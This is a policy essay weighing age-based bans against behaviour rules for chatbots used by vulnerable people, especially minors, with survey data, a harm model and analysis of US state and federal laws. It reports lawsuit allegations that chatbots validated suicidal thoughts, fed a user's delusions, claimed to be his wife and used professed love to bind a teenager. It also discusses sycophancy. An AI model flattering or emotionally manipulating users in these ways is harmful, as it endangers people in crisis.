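# Restricting Access or Shaping Behaviour: Two Strategies for Protecting Vulnerable Users of AI Chatbots

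## Two ways to protect people at risk from a chatbot

An AI chatbot is a program that answers typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. General-purpose chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, handle many tasks, from homework to computer code, and some people also talk to them about their troubles. Companion chatbots are meant for ongoing personal relationships, in which the program plays a friend, a partner or a fictional character. Character.AI and Replika are well-known examples.

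At-risk users are people who face more danger than most from chatbots because of their age, an illness, a crisis or dependence on the chatbot. To protect them, companies and lawmakers can block their access to the product, or let them keep using it but change how it behaves. The choice is hard because lonely and distressed people are the most likely to turn to a chatbot for support, and because someone who loses one chatbot can usually find another.

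### Who is at risk, and from what

Minors get most of the attention. In *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK): Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth*, Saha, Yu and Wang (2026) treat everyone under 18 as at risk, on the grounds that young people's development and circumstances expose them to more harm and leave them little power over the companies that run the technology. The category also includes adults who are in suicidal crisis, have psychosis (a condition in which someone loses touch with reality and may hold fixed false beliefs), have an eating disorder, or have come to depend on a chatbot. One person can belong to several of these groups.

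Much of what the public knows about the worst outcomes comes from lawsuits. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old boy who had died by suicide sued OpenAI. According to Saha and colleagues, the parents alleged that ChatGPT had validated his suicidal thoughts and given him information about self-harm. An article from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) describes two more cases. A Florida mother alleged that her 14-year-old son had grown deeply attached to a Character.AI character before he died by suicide. That case settled in January 2026. A father is suing Google over the death of his 36-year-old son, alleging that Gemini deepened the son's paranoia and delusions and eventually encouraged his suicide. According to the complaint, Gemini called itself the man's "wife" and sent him to rescue a humanoid robot from a warehouse near Miami's airport. Google replied that Gemini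 had referred him to crisis services. Both accounts could be true, since a chatbot can give a helpline number in one message and feed a delusion in the next. But these are allegations, and we can't learn from lawsuits how often such harm occurs.

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) lists failures that earlier studies of companion chatbots repeatedly found: sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them), replies that reinforce negative thoughts, and use of the chatbot in place of professional care. Sycophancy that is a small nuisance to someone choosing a sofa can be dangerous to someone who believes that strangers are following him.

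Dependence is easier to measure, at least roughly. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey of 1,204 US children aged 9 to 17, asked those who used AI how hard it would be to go without it for a month. Twenty percent answered "very" or "somewhat" hard, as did 42% of daily users. These answers are self-reports about AI in general, including homework help, so they do not amount to a diagnosis.

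### How many people use chatbots for support, and what they get

In the same survey, from March 2026, 67% of the children had used a chatbot. Of those who used any kind of AI, 37% had discussed feelings or personal problems with it, or roughly a third of all children in that age range. Surveys that asked narrower questions found smaller shares. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) found that 19.2% of 12- to 21-year-olds in November 2025 had asked a chatbot for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. A similar share, 19.8%, had received counselling from a professional. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) found that 12% of US teenagers were getting emotional support or advice from chatbots in autumn 2025. One in ten US adults also do this, according to Pew's *Search and work are the most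 common uses for chatbots* (2026), as do one in five of those under 30, according to its *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

Most of this support does not come from companion apps. UTS reports that 79% of Australian children aged 10 to 17 had used an AI companion or assistant, but only 8% had used a companion specifically. The Jed Foundation's *AI can be a bridge to care* reports a survey that the mental health charity ran with the research company Surgo Health, in which 69% of the young people who used generative AI for their mental health used tools not meant for that purpose. A rule that covers only companion products would therefore miss most of the conversations it is meant to reach.

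These surveys mostly sort people by age. Much less is known about how many adults with psychosis or an eating disorder use chatbots, though OpenAI has published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of crisis.

Among the young people in RAND's survey who had sought mental health advice from a chatbot, 92% called it somewhat or very helpful, though the researchers warn that this may reflect the chatbot's flattery more than good guidance. Sixty-three percent had told nobody they were doing it. In the Surgo Health survey, 65% had turned to AI because they had no one they trusted to confide in. Young people were two to three times as likely to use it if their caregivers had not supported them when they asked for help, or if they did not know that professional help was possible. The Jed Foundation's *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era* describes short-term emotional relief as common, but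 neutral or negative experiences as more frequent among those who used AI as a substitute for care. Chatbots seem to help isolated young people in some way, but nobody knows how much they still benefit after a few months.

The surveys do not show that chatbots make people ill, either. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and those who used it as a friend were lonelier, but Gallup could not tell whether the loneliness or the use came first. In NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), Kayla Anderson of the Jed Foundation says that students who use AI when distressed report more suicidal thoughts and attempts, but that either could be causing the other. The psychologist Anne Maheux told NPR that preliminary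 data suggest both that struggling children seek out AI and that AI may make things worse.

### The two strategies, and what lies between them

An **access limit** is a rule, such as a minimum age, that keeps a whole category of people from using a product or service. Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* argues for a minimum age of 18 for AI companions because their dangers outweigh their potential, "at least in their current form". That qualification is a significant concession, since a safer design could in principle reverse the conclusion.

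A **behaviour-level safeguard** changes what a chatbot notices, says or does while the person keeps access. The chatbot might stop agreeing with a delusion, steer a suicidal user towards a helpline or alert a parent. Ambrose (2026) argues for this approach in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. Ambrose counts nearly 100 chatbot safety bills in US states and objects that many copy age verification and blanket bans from social media, where Ambrose considers them ineffective. Ambrose wants safeguards aimed at documented harms, along with parental controls, so that children keep tools that benefit them.

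A **feature restriction** falls between the two. It removes one capability for a category of users but lets them use the rest. The teenage version of ChatGPT, for instance, restricts sexual, romantic and violent role-play but still lets teenagers use it to study or write. There is some reason to restrict role-play in particular, because *Frictionless Love* (2026) found that signs of behavioural addiction differ with the role the companion plays, and suggests stricter requirements for high-risk roles such as romantic partner. Some users would accept such restrictions. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, one user recommended sensible limits for younger people and a block on sexual material. Another wrote that an app had helped them manage their mental health, but that they could no longer use it because they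 were still a minor.

Lawmakers can combine these measures. In *AI Companions & Harms to Children*, Nguyen, Meyer and Levine list both a ban on chatbots for children and a duty of care, which would require developers to protect minors in how they design, release and monitor a system. A company could also bar younger children and give older ones a modified product.

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) defines a companion as harmful if people are worse off with it than they would be with either no companion or a more responsibly designed one. Access limits aim for the first alternative, and behaviour-level safeguards aim for the second. In practice, people may still use a companion despite an access limit. Some will keep or regain access to the same product (**circumvention**). UTS describes a Canadian case in which a 17-year-old who later carried out a school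 shooting opened a second account after OpenAI banned the first. Others will move to another product (**substitution**), which may be safer or more dangerous.

### Both strategies depend on knowing who is a minor

A company that sets a minimum age or offers a special version for teenagers has to know which users are under the relevant age. **Age assurance** is the general term for any method of establishing a user's age, including a typed birth date, a document check, a face estimate or a prediction from behaviour. Alajaji (2025), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, complains in *Age Verification, Estimation, Assurance, Oh My! A Guide to the Terminology* that people often use "age verification" and "age estimation" interchangeably. Verification usually involves proof, such as a passport, while estimation is a guess.

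Age limits go mostly unenforced when age checks are weak. Most popular chatbots set a minimum age of 13, according to NPR, yet Common Sense Media found that 58% of 9- to 12-year-olds had used one. Some did so without lying about their age, because ChatGPT works without an account.

OpenAI tries to identify teenagers by estimating users' ages. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced a version for anyone who gives an age from 13 to 17 or whom the company's system estimates to be under 18. OpenAI places these users in it automatically. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals the system uses: how long the account has existed, the times of day when the person is active, patterns of use over time and the person's stated age. When the system is not confident, OpenAI defaults to the safer version. An adult mistaken for a teenager can send a selfie or an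 identity document to Persona, an outside company. If Persona confirms the person is 18 or older, OpenAI removes the teenage protections and stops predicting that person's age, as OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains.

The same page acknowledges that the prediction "is not perfect". The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the system had at times classed about 12% of minors as adults. If that rate held for all of the roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, about 12 million of them would be classed as adults. The system also mistakes adults for minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* described adults stuck in the teenage version who had to hand over more personal details to get out. With a given set of signals, OpenAI can reduce one error only by accepting more of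 the other. If it treats more doubtful cases as minors, it misses fewer teenagers but asks more adults for their faces and passports.

A minor who passes as an adult gets past an access limit. If the chatbot has a separate version for teenagers, the same minor gets the adult version, with none of the teenage protections. The error therefore weakens both strategies, though it does not affect safeguards that apply to every user.

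A company cannot use age to identify which adults are at risk. The teenage version of ChatGPT reduces content that promotes unhealthy dieting, but an adult with anorexia does not qualify for it. To protect adults in crisis, a company must either change the chatbot for everyone or work out from the conversation who is in trouble.

### A simple model of the harm that remains

Some arithmetic makes the comparison clearer. Take a group of at-risk users who already use a chatbot. Before any rule, the product causes harm among them at a rate h(0), say serious harms per 1,000 users a year. An access limit splits the group in three. A share k keeps access, a share m moves to another product, and the rest, 1−k−m, quit. Each part has its own harm rate: h(k) for those who keep access, h(m) for those who move and h(q) for those who quit. (The letters in brackets are only labels for the groups.) The expected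 harm under the limit is then

k·h(k) + m·h(m) + (1−k−m)·h(q)

Under behaviour-level safeguards everyone stays, and the safeguards prevent a share e of the harm. What remains is

(1−e)·h(0)

The following numbers are invented and only illustrate how the formulas behave. Suppose h(0) is 10 and safeguards prevent 60% of the harm, so e is 0.6. People who keep access still face a rate of 10, and the alternative products are twice as dangerous, with a rate of 20.

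| Policy | k | m | h(q) | Harm left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No policy | – | – | – | 10 |
| Safeguards, e = 0.6 | – | – | – | 4 |
| Access limit that many evade | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 | 10 |
| Access limit that few evade | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 3 |
| Access limit that few evade, quitters lose support | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2 | 4.6 |

In the third row, 40% keep access and contribute 4, while 30% move and contribute 6. The total is 10, the same as before, even though the 30% who quit come to no harm. In the fourth row, those who keep access contribute 1 and those who move contribute 2, so the limit leaves less harm than the safeguards. The last row differs only in that quitters lose support that did them some good, a loss of 2 each. Because 80% of the group quit, this adds 1.6 to the total, and the safeguards again leave less harm.

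With these harm rates, and if quitters lose nothing by quitting, the limit is the better option only if k + 2m is below 0.4. Each person who moves to the more dangerous product counts as much as two who never left. If the two shares are equal, each must stay under about 13%, or under about 8% if quitters bear a loss of 2.

Errors in age assurance can weaken both strategies. Suppose the safeguards exist only in a teenage version and the system mistakes 12% of minors for adults. The safeguards then reach 88% of minors and prevent about 53% of the harm, so the remaining harm is 4.7 instead of 4. Under an access limit, the same 12% would keep access.

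The model understates the harm under both strategies in places. It assumes that nobody leaves a chatbot because of its safeguards, but some people will if they find it preachy or dull. If 10% of users moved to the product with a harm rate of 20, the harm under safeguards would rise from 4 to 5.6. Setting h(k) equal to h(0) is also optimistic about restricting access. A company that bars minors has less reason to build a version for them, so those who get in anyway may use a product that isn't adapted to their age. They may also be the users in most danger. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a tenth of the group faces a rate of 82 and everyone else a rate of 2, which averages 10. A limit that removes everyone except that tenth would close 90% of the accounts but leave 8.2 of the original 10 in harm.

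### What the cases have to supply

The first things to find out are the shares k and m, but companies rarely publish either. A count of closed accounts is an intermediate measure, which is easy to observe and is used in place of the harm itself. It does not show who opened a new account or went elsewhere. To measure m, researchers have to follow people after they leave.

The harm rate h(m) is even harder to estimate, because it requires health outcomes for people using products that may not keep or share records. Older bans, such as those on drugs, are useful here because researchers have had decades to find out what people switched to and how it affected them.

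The loss to quitters, h(q), probably depends on when the rule takes effect. A child who has never had a chatbot loses little by not getting one, but a teenager who has confided in one for two years may lose a good deal. Knox and colleagues list vulnerability to a product's withdrawal among the potentially harmful traits of AI companions. The weight given to this loss also depends partly on how harm is defined. Knox and colleagues do not count a failure to benefit as a harm, whereas the model above includes lost support in full. Someone who takes their view would set h(q) lower and see access limits more favourably. The value could even be negative if losing the chatbot led people to talk to a doctor or a friend.

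The case for safeguards depends on e, and the evidence so far is thin. Saha and colleagues reviewed 100 studies and found that for most risks researchers had only proposed countermeasures. Few had built any, and fewer had evaluated them, often by technical performance and not by protection from harm. In the tests they cite, companion chatbots responded inappropriately in nearly 80% of simulated adolescent crises, and the best moderation system missed about one in three risky conversations between young people and AI. Even a good score would leave e unknown, because estimating it requires finding out what happened to the people who read the replies. *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026) points out that a reply can avoid all prohibited content and still be dismissive or unhelpful to a young person in a vulnerable situation. A test that checks for prohibited content would pass such a reply.

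## Chatbot laws for minors: barring the user or barring the feature

American lawmakers are trying both strategies to protect minors. A bill in Congress, the GUARD Act, would bar everyone under 18 from companion chatbots. New York lets minors use chatbots but prohibits twelve kinds of chatbot behaviour towards them. California requires companies that serve minors to assess risks, limit session times and undergo audits. Twelve states had passed some form of chatbot safety law by July 2026, according to LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. Australia combines several kinds of limit, and a British plan of June 2026 would reserve romantic chatbots for adults. The British plan would bar minors entirely from an app that offers only an AI girlfriend, but would bar them only from the romantic features of a general-purpose chatbot.

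The main provisions in New York and California start in 2027, so nobody can measure their effects yet. Their wording shows that they would affect many adults as well as minors.

### The GUARD Act would remove minors from companions

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and senators of both parties introduced the *GUARD Act* (2025) in the U.S. Senate in October 2025. The Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to Senator Hawley's office in *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). The committee sent it to the full Senate on 11 May with an entirely new text.

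The rewrite makes a large difference to adults because the original text would have required everyone who used a general-purpose chatbot to have an account and prove their age. The new text requires this only for AI companions. Some descriptions of the bill still fit the older version. For example, Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school, reported after the committee vote that all chatbots would have to verify users' ages.

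The U.S. Senate's new text, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026), defines an AI companion as a chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction in one of two ways. The first is to persistently express affection or attachment, or engage with the user's emotional disclosures. The second is to keep up a persona and present itself as a sentient being, a fictional character or a social entity. Character.AI's characters plainly fit this definition, but ChatGPT is harder to place. A teenager who tells it about a break-up is making an emotional disclosure, and a court would have to decide whether a sympathetic reply simulates emotional interaction. If it does, the bill bars minors from using ChatGPT at all, even for homework, unless OpenAI makes it respond more coldly.

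Companies would have to freeze every existing companion account on the day the law took effect, 180 days after enactment. Adults would get theirs back once they had proved their age, but minors would not. The bill does not require companies to phase out minors' access gradually or direct them to other support. Teenagers with long-standing companions would lose them overnight, so the loss to quitters, h(q) in the model above, could be high.

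The bill also regulates chatbots' behaviour. Every chatbot would have to disclose at the start of each conversation that it is an AI, and none could claim to be human or a licensed professional. A company could be fined up to $250,000 per offence for knowingly or recklessly offering a chatbot that engaged minors in sexually explicit conduct or induced them to harm themselves or others. Breaking the account and age-check rules would carry civil penalties of the same size. States could keep laws that protect users at least as well.

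The GUARD Act's prospects are uncertain. The House passed a package of online safety bills for children in June, but PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) describes differences with the Senate that leave federal regulation unclear. Several senators have called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. A rival Senate bill lacks the GUARD Act's emphasis on exclusion. Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) describes it as a federal framework for child safety, privacy and parental control. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reported that Congress had still done little to regulate AI at the end of October, so for now the states make the rules.

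### New York's twelve prohibited features

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) applies to any "covered AI companion", which it defines as a generative AI system with a natural-language interface, in writing or sound, that gives ongoing, adaptive responses. This definition includes general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. The law exempts customer service bots, systems that businesses use internally, and research or technical tools, but a research tool qualifies only if it cannot respond on other topics.

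California's SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, overlaps with much of New York's law. The table below lists each New York category, lettered as in that state's law, beside the closest California rule.

| New York bars features that... | Closest rule in California's SB 1119 |
| --- | --- |
| (a) suggest the chatbot is a person or character who is human, alive or has human emotions | No claims to be human, conscious, sentient or capable of emotion |
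| (b) state or imply a personal or professional relationship, or a role of authority | No romantic interest, and no claim to understand the child through a special relationship |
| (c) present outputs as the chatbot's personal opinions or as emotional appeals | No requests for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going |
| (d) flatter the user or show sycophancy | No excessive praise out of proportion to the context |
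| (e) bring up the user's emotions unprompted, beyond a direct response | No encouragement to rely on the chatbot for emotional support |
| (f) use health or personal information from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours before | Long-term memory off by default, with exceptions for safety and for some 16- and 17-year-olds |
| (g) deceive minors about the chatbot's mechanical, non-sentient nature | Repeated notices that the child is dealing with an AI |
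| (h) simulate companionship or deceive minors in other ways that the attorney general identifies by regulation | None |
| (i) endorse, promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or unlawful or abusive use of drugs or alcohol | No encouragement of self-harm, disordered eating, drugs, alcohol or harm to others |
| (j) encourage secrecy, isolation or avoidance of professional or adult help | No discouraging a child from raising concerns with an adult, and no help in hiding use |
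| (k) put engagement ahead of the chatbot's safety guardrails | No discouraging breaks, and default time limits |
| (l) produce, describe or facilitate sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material | No obscene or sexual abuse material |

The two states differ most in how well a company has to perform. California requires "reasonable measures" to prevent the listed behaviour. New York prohibits a design feature that generates such an output "at any point" in an interaction. Because a chatbot generates each reply anew, its developer can make bad replies rare but can't rule them out. If a carefully tested chatbot still flatters a teenager once in a thousand replies, the company has probably complied with California's law but may have broken New York's. The attorney general is unlikely to sue over one compliment, but the company would be relying on the attorney general's discretion.

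Several categories also cover ordinary conversation. A chatbot that suggests cutting the second paragraph of an essay is arguably giving a personal opinion (c). One that plays Abraham Lincoln for a history lesson is presenting itself as a human being (a), and one that introduces itself as a pupil's maths tutor is implying a professional relationship (b). Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection non-profit, told Levy that it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

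More seriously, two of the prohibitions could interfere with crisis safeguards. Suppose a 15-year-old tells a chatbot on Monday that she has thought about killing herself, and on Tuesday, in a new session, asks how many painkillers are dangerous. A good safeguard would connect the two messages, but category (f) bars the chatbot from using Monday's information, and the law has no exception for safety. California's definition of memory, by contrast, excludes information necessary to keep the child safe. Category (e) could also discourage a chatbot from asking a child who seems distressed whether she is all right. New York's attorney general can issue regulations that might resolve this, but companies must comply from January.

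That office has an unusually large role. It helped develop the bill with Common Sense Media, according to a New York State Senate announcement. It can add to the list under category (h). It also enforces the law and can seek up to $25,000 per violation, as well as damages, the return of profits and the destruction of algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data.

### How California moved from disclosures to audits

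Two California bills reached Governor Newsom's desk in 2025. On 13 October he signed SB 243 (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025), which requires companies to maintain a protocol against suicide and self-harm content and to refer users of any age who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the chatbot is an AI, remind the user to take a break at least every three hours and take reasonable measures against sexual images. New York had already passed a similar law, which requires crisis referrals and three-hourly reminders for users of all ages, according to the public radio station WSHU (2025).

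From July 2027, companies must also tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many crisis referrals their chatbots have issued. This count is an intermediate measure because it does not show whether anyone called a helpline. It could rise because more users are in crisis, because detection has improved or because the chatbot sends helpline numbers to people who don't need them.

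Newsom vetoed the other bill, AB 1064. It would have barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to a child unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of six kinds of behaviour, including encouraging self-harm, offering unsupervised therapy and being excessively sycophantic. He wrote in his veto message that such broad restrictions "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" (California Legislature, *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)*, 2025). He promised to work on a new bill that would let young people use AI safely.

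The legislature named SB 1119 Adam's Law after Adam Raine, the 16-year-old whose parents sued OpenAI. The state Senate passed an earlier version 39 to 0, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). OpenAI also supported the law, Lecher reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (2026).

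From July 2027, a company must assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot, and take reasonable measures against those it finds. It no longer has to prove that the chatbot is incapable of harm. Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026) calls these assessments annual, but the enacted text, published by CalMatters (2026), ties them to releases. The first independent audit of an existing chatbot is due by January 2029, and later ones follow every two years, or sooner if a planned change increases the risk to children.

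The auditors examine whether the company has followed its policies and how it tested its safeguards, but they do not have to find out what happened to the children. The public gets only a high-level summary, and any full report that the attorney general obtains stays confidential. Researchers who want to estimate e, the share of harm that safeguards prevent, will therefore learn little from these audits unless companies volunteer more.

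By default, SB 1119 also limits a child to one hour per session and two hours a day, and turns off push notifications. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. The daily limit applies separately to each company's chatbots, so a teenager who reaches it on ChatGPT can switch to Gemini.

The statute is more flexible than the duty Lecher describes to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. If the company finds a credible and imminent threat, it must either notify a parent with a linked account or offer the child a direct connection to a crisis line. It may not notify the parent if doing so risks serious harm to the child. If the company knows that its chatbot's conversations with a child led to serious self-harm or death, it must inform a parent where practicable. Allowing a choice before such harm occurs seems sensible, because some children in crisis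 are afraid of their parents, and a teenager who expects an alert may take the conversation to another product.

### When excluding minors is cheaper than protecting them

Newsom's worry about AB 1064 also applies to New York's law. The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* (2026), a memo from a New York employers' association about an earlier draft, argued that the bill "would effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential tools. Even the bill's supporters used the word "ban", in the New York State Senate's release on the first committee vote, *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee* (2026).

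Whether a feature list becomes a ban depends largely on money. Suppose a company already pays for age checks, which it needs in New York if it wants to offer adults the prohibited features. It now has to decide whether to build a separate version for minors. Let n be the number of minors it could serve, r the yearly revenue from each, F the yearly cost of the minors' version, p the expected number of penalised violations per minor per year, and L the penalty for each. Serving minors pays only if

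n·(r − p·L) > F

If r is $20 and F is $1 million, both invented figures, a company that never pays a penalty breaks even at 50,000 minors. If it expects one maximum penalty of $25,000 a year for every 2,500 minors, the expected cost is $10 per minor and it needs 100,000 minors to break even. At one penalty for every 1,250 minors, the expected cost equals the revenue, so no number of minors makes the business worthwhile.

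A company as large as OpenAI can spread the fixed cost of complying over millions of teenagers, some of whom will later pay as adults, but a small companion app can't. New York's law may therefore lead the largest companies to restrict features for minors and small ones to bar minors entirely, if the small ones obey it. Some small companies might prefer to apply the restrictions to all users, but one that sells AI girlfriends would lose most of its product.

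California's law makes it even less burdensome to exclude minors. Most of its duties apply only to companies that allow children to use their chatbots. A company that prohibits minors has to check ages and publish a description of how it does so, but it faces no requirements for risk assessments, time limits or audits under SB 1119. A child who gets past the check then uses the adult product, with little protection beyond the crisis referrals required by SB 243.

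California's new social media law requires companies either to stop offering features such as infinite scroll to users under 16 or to keep those users off their platforms, according to Lecher. The Electronic Frontier Foundation objected that the law defines addictive features so broadly that the result would be a full ban. The industry coalition against AB 1064 made the same argument about chatbots, giving the example of a general-purpose chatbot that offers tips on healthy eating. Most people would find the tips useful, but someone with an eating disorder might take them as encouragement, and the company would be liable even though it had no way of knowing about the disorder.

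That is a good argument against a "not foreseeably capable" standard and a fairly good one against New York's "at any point" wording. It is much weaker against SB 1119, which a company satisfies by taking reasonable precautions.

### How an age check reaches adults

A law that protects only minors still requires adults to show that they are not minors. How much this burdens them depends on what happens if they refuse.

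Under the GUARD Act, an adult who refuses to verify their age loses access to the companion chatbot. The company may accept an identity document, age information that comes from a bank account, operating system or app store and is based on such a document, or another commercially reasonable method. A typed birth date is not enough on its own, and the company must repeat the check periodically. The bill limits how long companies may keep the data and forbids them to sell or share it.

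In New York, an adult who refuses an age check can still use the chatbot, but without the twelve features. The company may provide those only if the user is not a known minor and it has used a permitted method to establish this. The Business Council's memo on an earlier draft, *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, calls these standards contradictory because the definition of a minor depends on what the company actually knows, while the second condition requires it to check everyone. Since both conditions must hold, a company can't avoid the check by claiming ignorance. Users get a choice of methods, including at least one that needs no government document or keeps them anonymous to the chatbot company. After the check, the company must delete the data unless other rules require it to keep them.

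California lets companies avoid age checks by relying on an age signal from the user's operating system or app store, or by giving the children's protections to everyone.

This last option could help at-risk adults. An adult with psychosis or an eating disorder would benefit from a chatbot that doesn't flatter users, claim to be conscious or encourage disordered eating. New York's default has a similar effect on adults who never verify their age. The same adults might also lose a companion they depend on, and the laws don't distinguish people who have reason to fear an identity check from those who can't be bothered with one. Companies will want to verify paying adults quickly, so the adults who use a chatbot most are the least likely to stay in the protected version.

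### The case for bans and the case against them

Supporters of limits argue that a company should show that a product is safe before offering it to children. The coalition behind AB 1064, led by Common Sense Media, wrote that children were using these products without safety standards, and that its own tests had easily produced harmful sexual content and dangerous advice. Some bereaved parents see waiting for better evidence as experimenting on other people's children. LaCasse reports that at the signing in New York, Hochul shared a letter from a California mother whose 16-year-old son had told a chatbot, but not his parents, that he wanted to die. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) describes Cynthia Montoya of Colorado, whose daughter Juliana started using chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year.

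Opponents answer that nobody can prove a general-purpose chatbot safe, so requiring proof amounts to a ban. SB 1119 shows that lawmakers can require evidence before release without requiring proof. Its weaknesses are that the company writes its own assessment and that independent auditors may not see an existing product until 2029.

Many supporters think the danger comes from the attachment, whatever individual messages contain. The legislature's analysis of AB 1064 quotes from the conversations of Sewell Setzer III, the Florida boy whose mother sued Character.AI. When he mentioned suicide, the character told him not to talk like that, but also that it would die if it lost him. A filter for messages that encourage suicide could well pass this one, because it discourages suicide. The claim of love may have made it dangerous, and New York's categories (a) to (c) are meant to prevent such claims.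 The coalition adds that about a third of teenagers use AI companions for social purposes and often find the exchanges as satisfying as those with real friends.

The objection to a ban is that it would be hardest on teenagers who have nobody else to confide in. Supporters can answer that losing a substitute for care might lead some of them to better help. Both could be true of different teenagers.

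In his veto message, Newsom argued more generally that adolescents have to learn to use AI because it will be part of their lives. The Business Council warned that students from poorer households, who may use a chatbot instead of a private tutor, would suffer most if companies withdrew their products. A ban that covers only companion chatbots leaves tutoring available, which is a good reason to prefer the GUARD Act's new text to its old one. This advantage holds only if courts read the definition of a companion narrowly.

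The profit motive is another argument for limits. Hawley said at the committee vote that no amount of profit justified what had happened to the families present, and the California State Assembly's *Protecting Children from Harmful AI Chatbots* criticizes technologies developed for profit and not for children's well-being. A company that earns more when users stay longer has equally strong motives to make its chatbot affectionate and to weaken safeguards that drive users away. McQue reports that technology companies have tried to write state rules that exempt some of their key products.

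Ambrose, who prefers parental controls to bans, warns that differing state laws would make compliance harder without protecting children. But parental controls require a parent who knows what the child is doing, and most of the young people in RAND's survey who had sought advice from chatbots had told no one. California addresses this by locking the default settings until a parent links an account.

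Civil liberties and privacy groups have criticised the GUARD Act's language as overly broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. The AB 1064 coalition defended broad definitions, arguing that companion features regularly appear in products not sold as companions. This argument is strong, since Adam Raine was using ChatGPT and most young people who turn to AI for their mental health use general-purpose tools. But a ban with a broader definition also blocks more ordinary uses. A list of prohibited behaviours can cover general-purpose chatbots while blocking fewer of these uses, as long as companies can realistically comply with it.

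Limits may also push minors towards worse products. A teenager turned away by a large company can try a small app that ignores the rules, or run a downloadable model at home, where no company checks anything. New York's attorney general can sue companies outside the state, but has to find them and make them pay. California may add to the problem by exempting companies with yearly revenue below $500 million from its independent audits until 2032. These companies still have their other duties, but they are the ones a teenager might move to from ChatGPT.

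## Drugs, nicotine and alcohol: what bans and harm reduction did

Governments restrict drugs, tobacco and alcohol, and some have also tried harm reduction, which accepts that people will keep doing something risky and tries to make it less dangerous. Neither approach is always better. The American drinking age prevents deaths even though many young people ignore it, while a safer version of a painkiller led some of its users to switch to heroin.

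### A painkiller that became harder to crush

OxyContin is a brand of oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, that Purdue Pharma began selling in 1996. Each tablet releases its drug over 12 hours, so it holds a large dose of 10 to 80 milligrams, compared with 2.5 to 10 in Percocet, another oxycodone pill. People who crushed the tablet could snort or inject the whole dose at once. In August 2010, Purdue stopped shipping the old tablet and replaced it with one that turned gummy when crushed. The new tablet still relieved pain for patients who swallowed it whole.

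Nobody lost access to OxyContin, so the change was closer to a behaviour-level safeguard than an access limit. Self-reported misuse fell by about 40% nationally between 2010 and 2014. But over the same years the heroin death rate more than tripled, from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people, after barely moving for a decade.

The timing alone doesn't prove that the new tablet was responsible, because Florida was also cracking down on "pill mills", clinics that prescribed opioids freely, and other states were adopting programmes to monitor prescriptions. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) isolated the tablet's effect by comparing states. Before 2010, the share of people aged 12 or over who misused OxyContin in a given year ranged from 0.26% in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island. If the new tablet drove people to heroin, heroin deaths should have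 risen more in Rhode Island, where a larger share of people had misused the old one. A nationwide fall in the price of heroin, by contrast, would have affected both states.

The researchers estimated the equation

Y(s,t) = α(s) + γ(t) + δ(t)·M(s) + error

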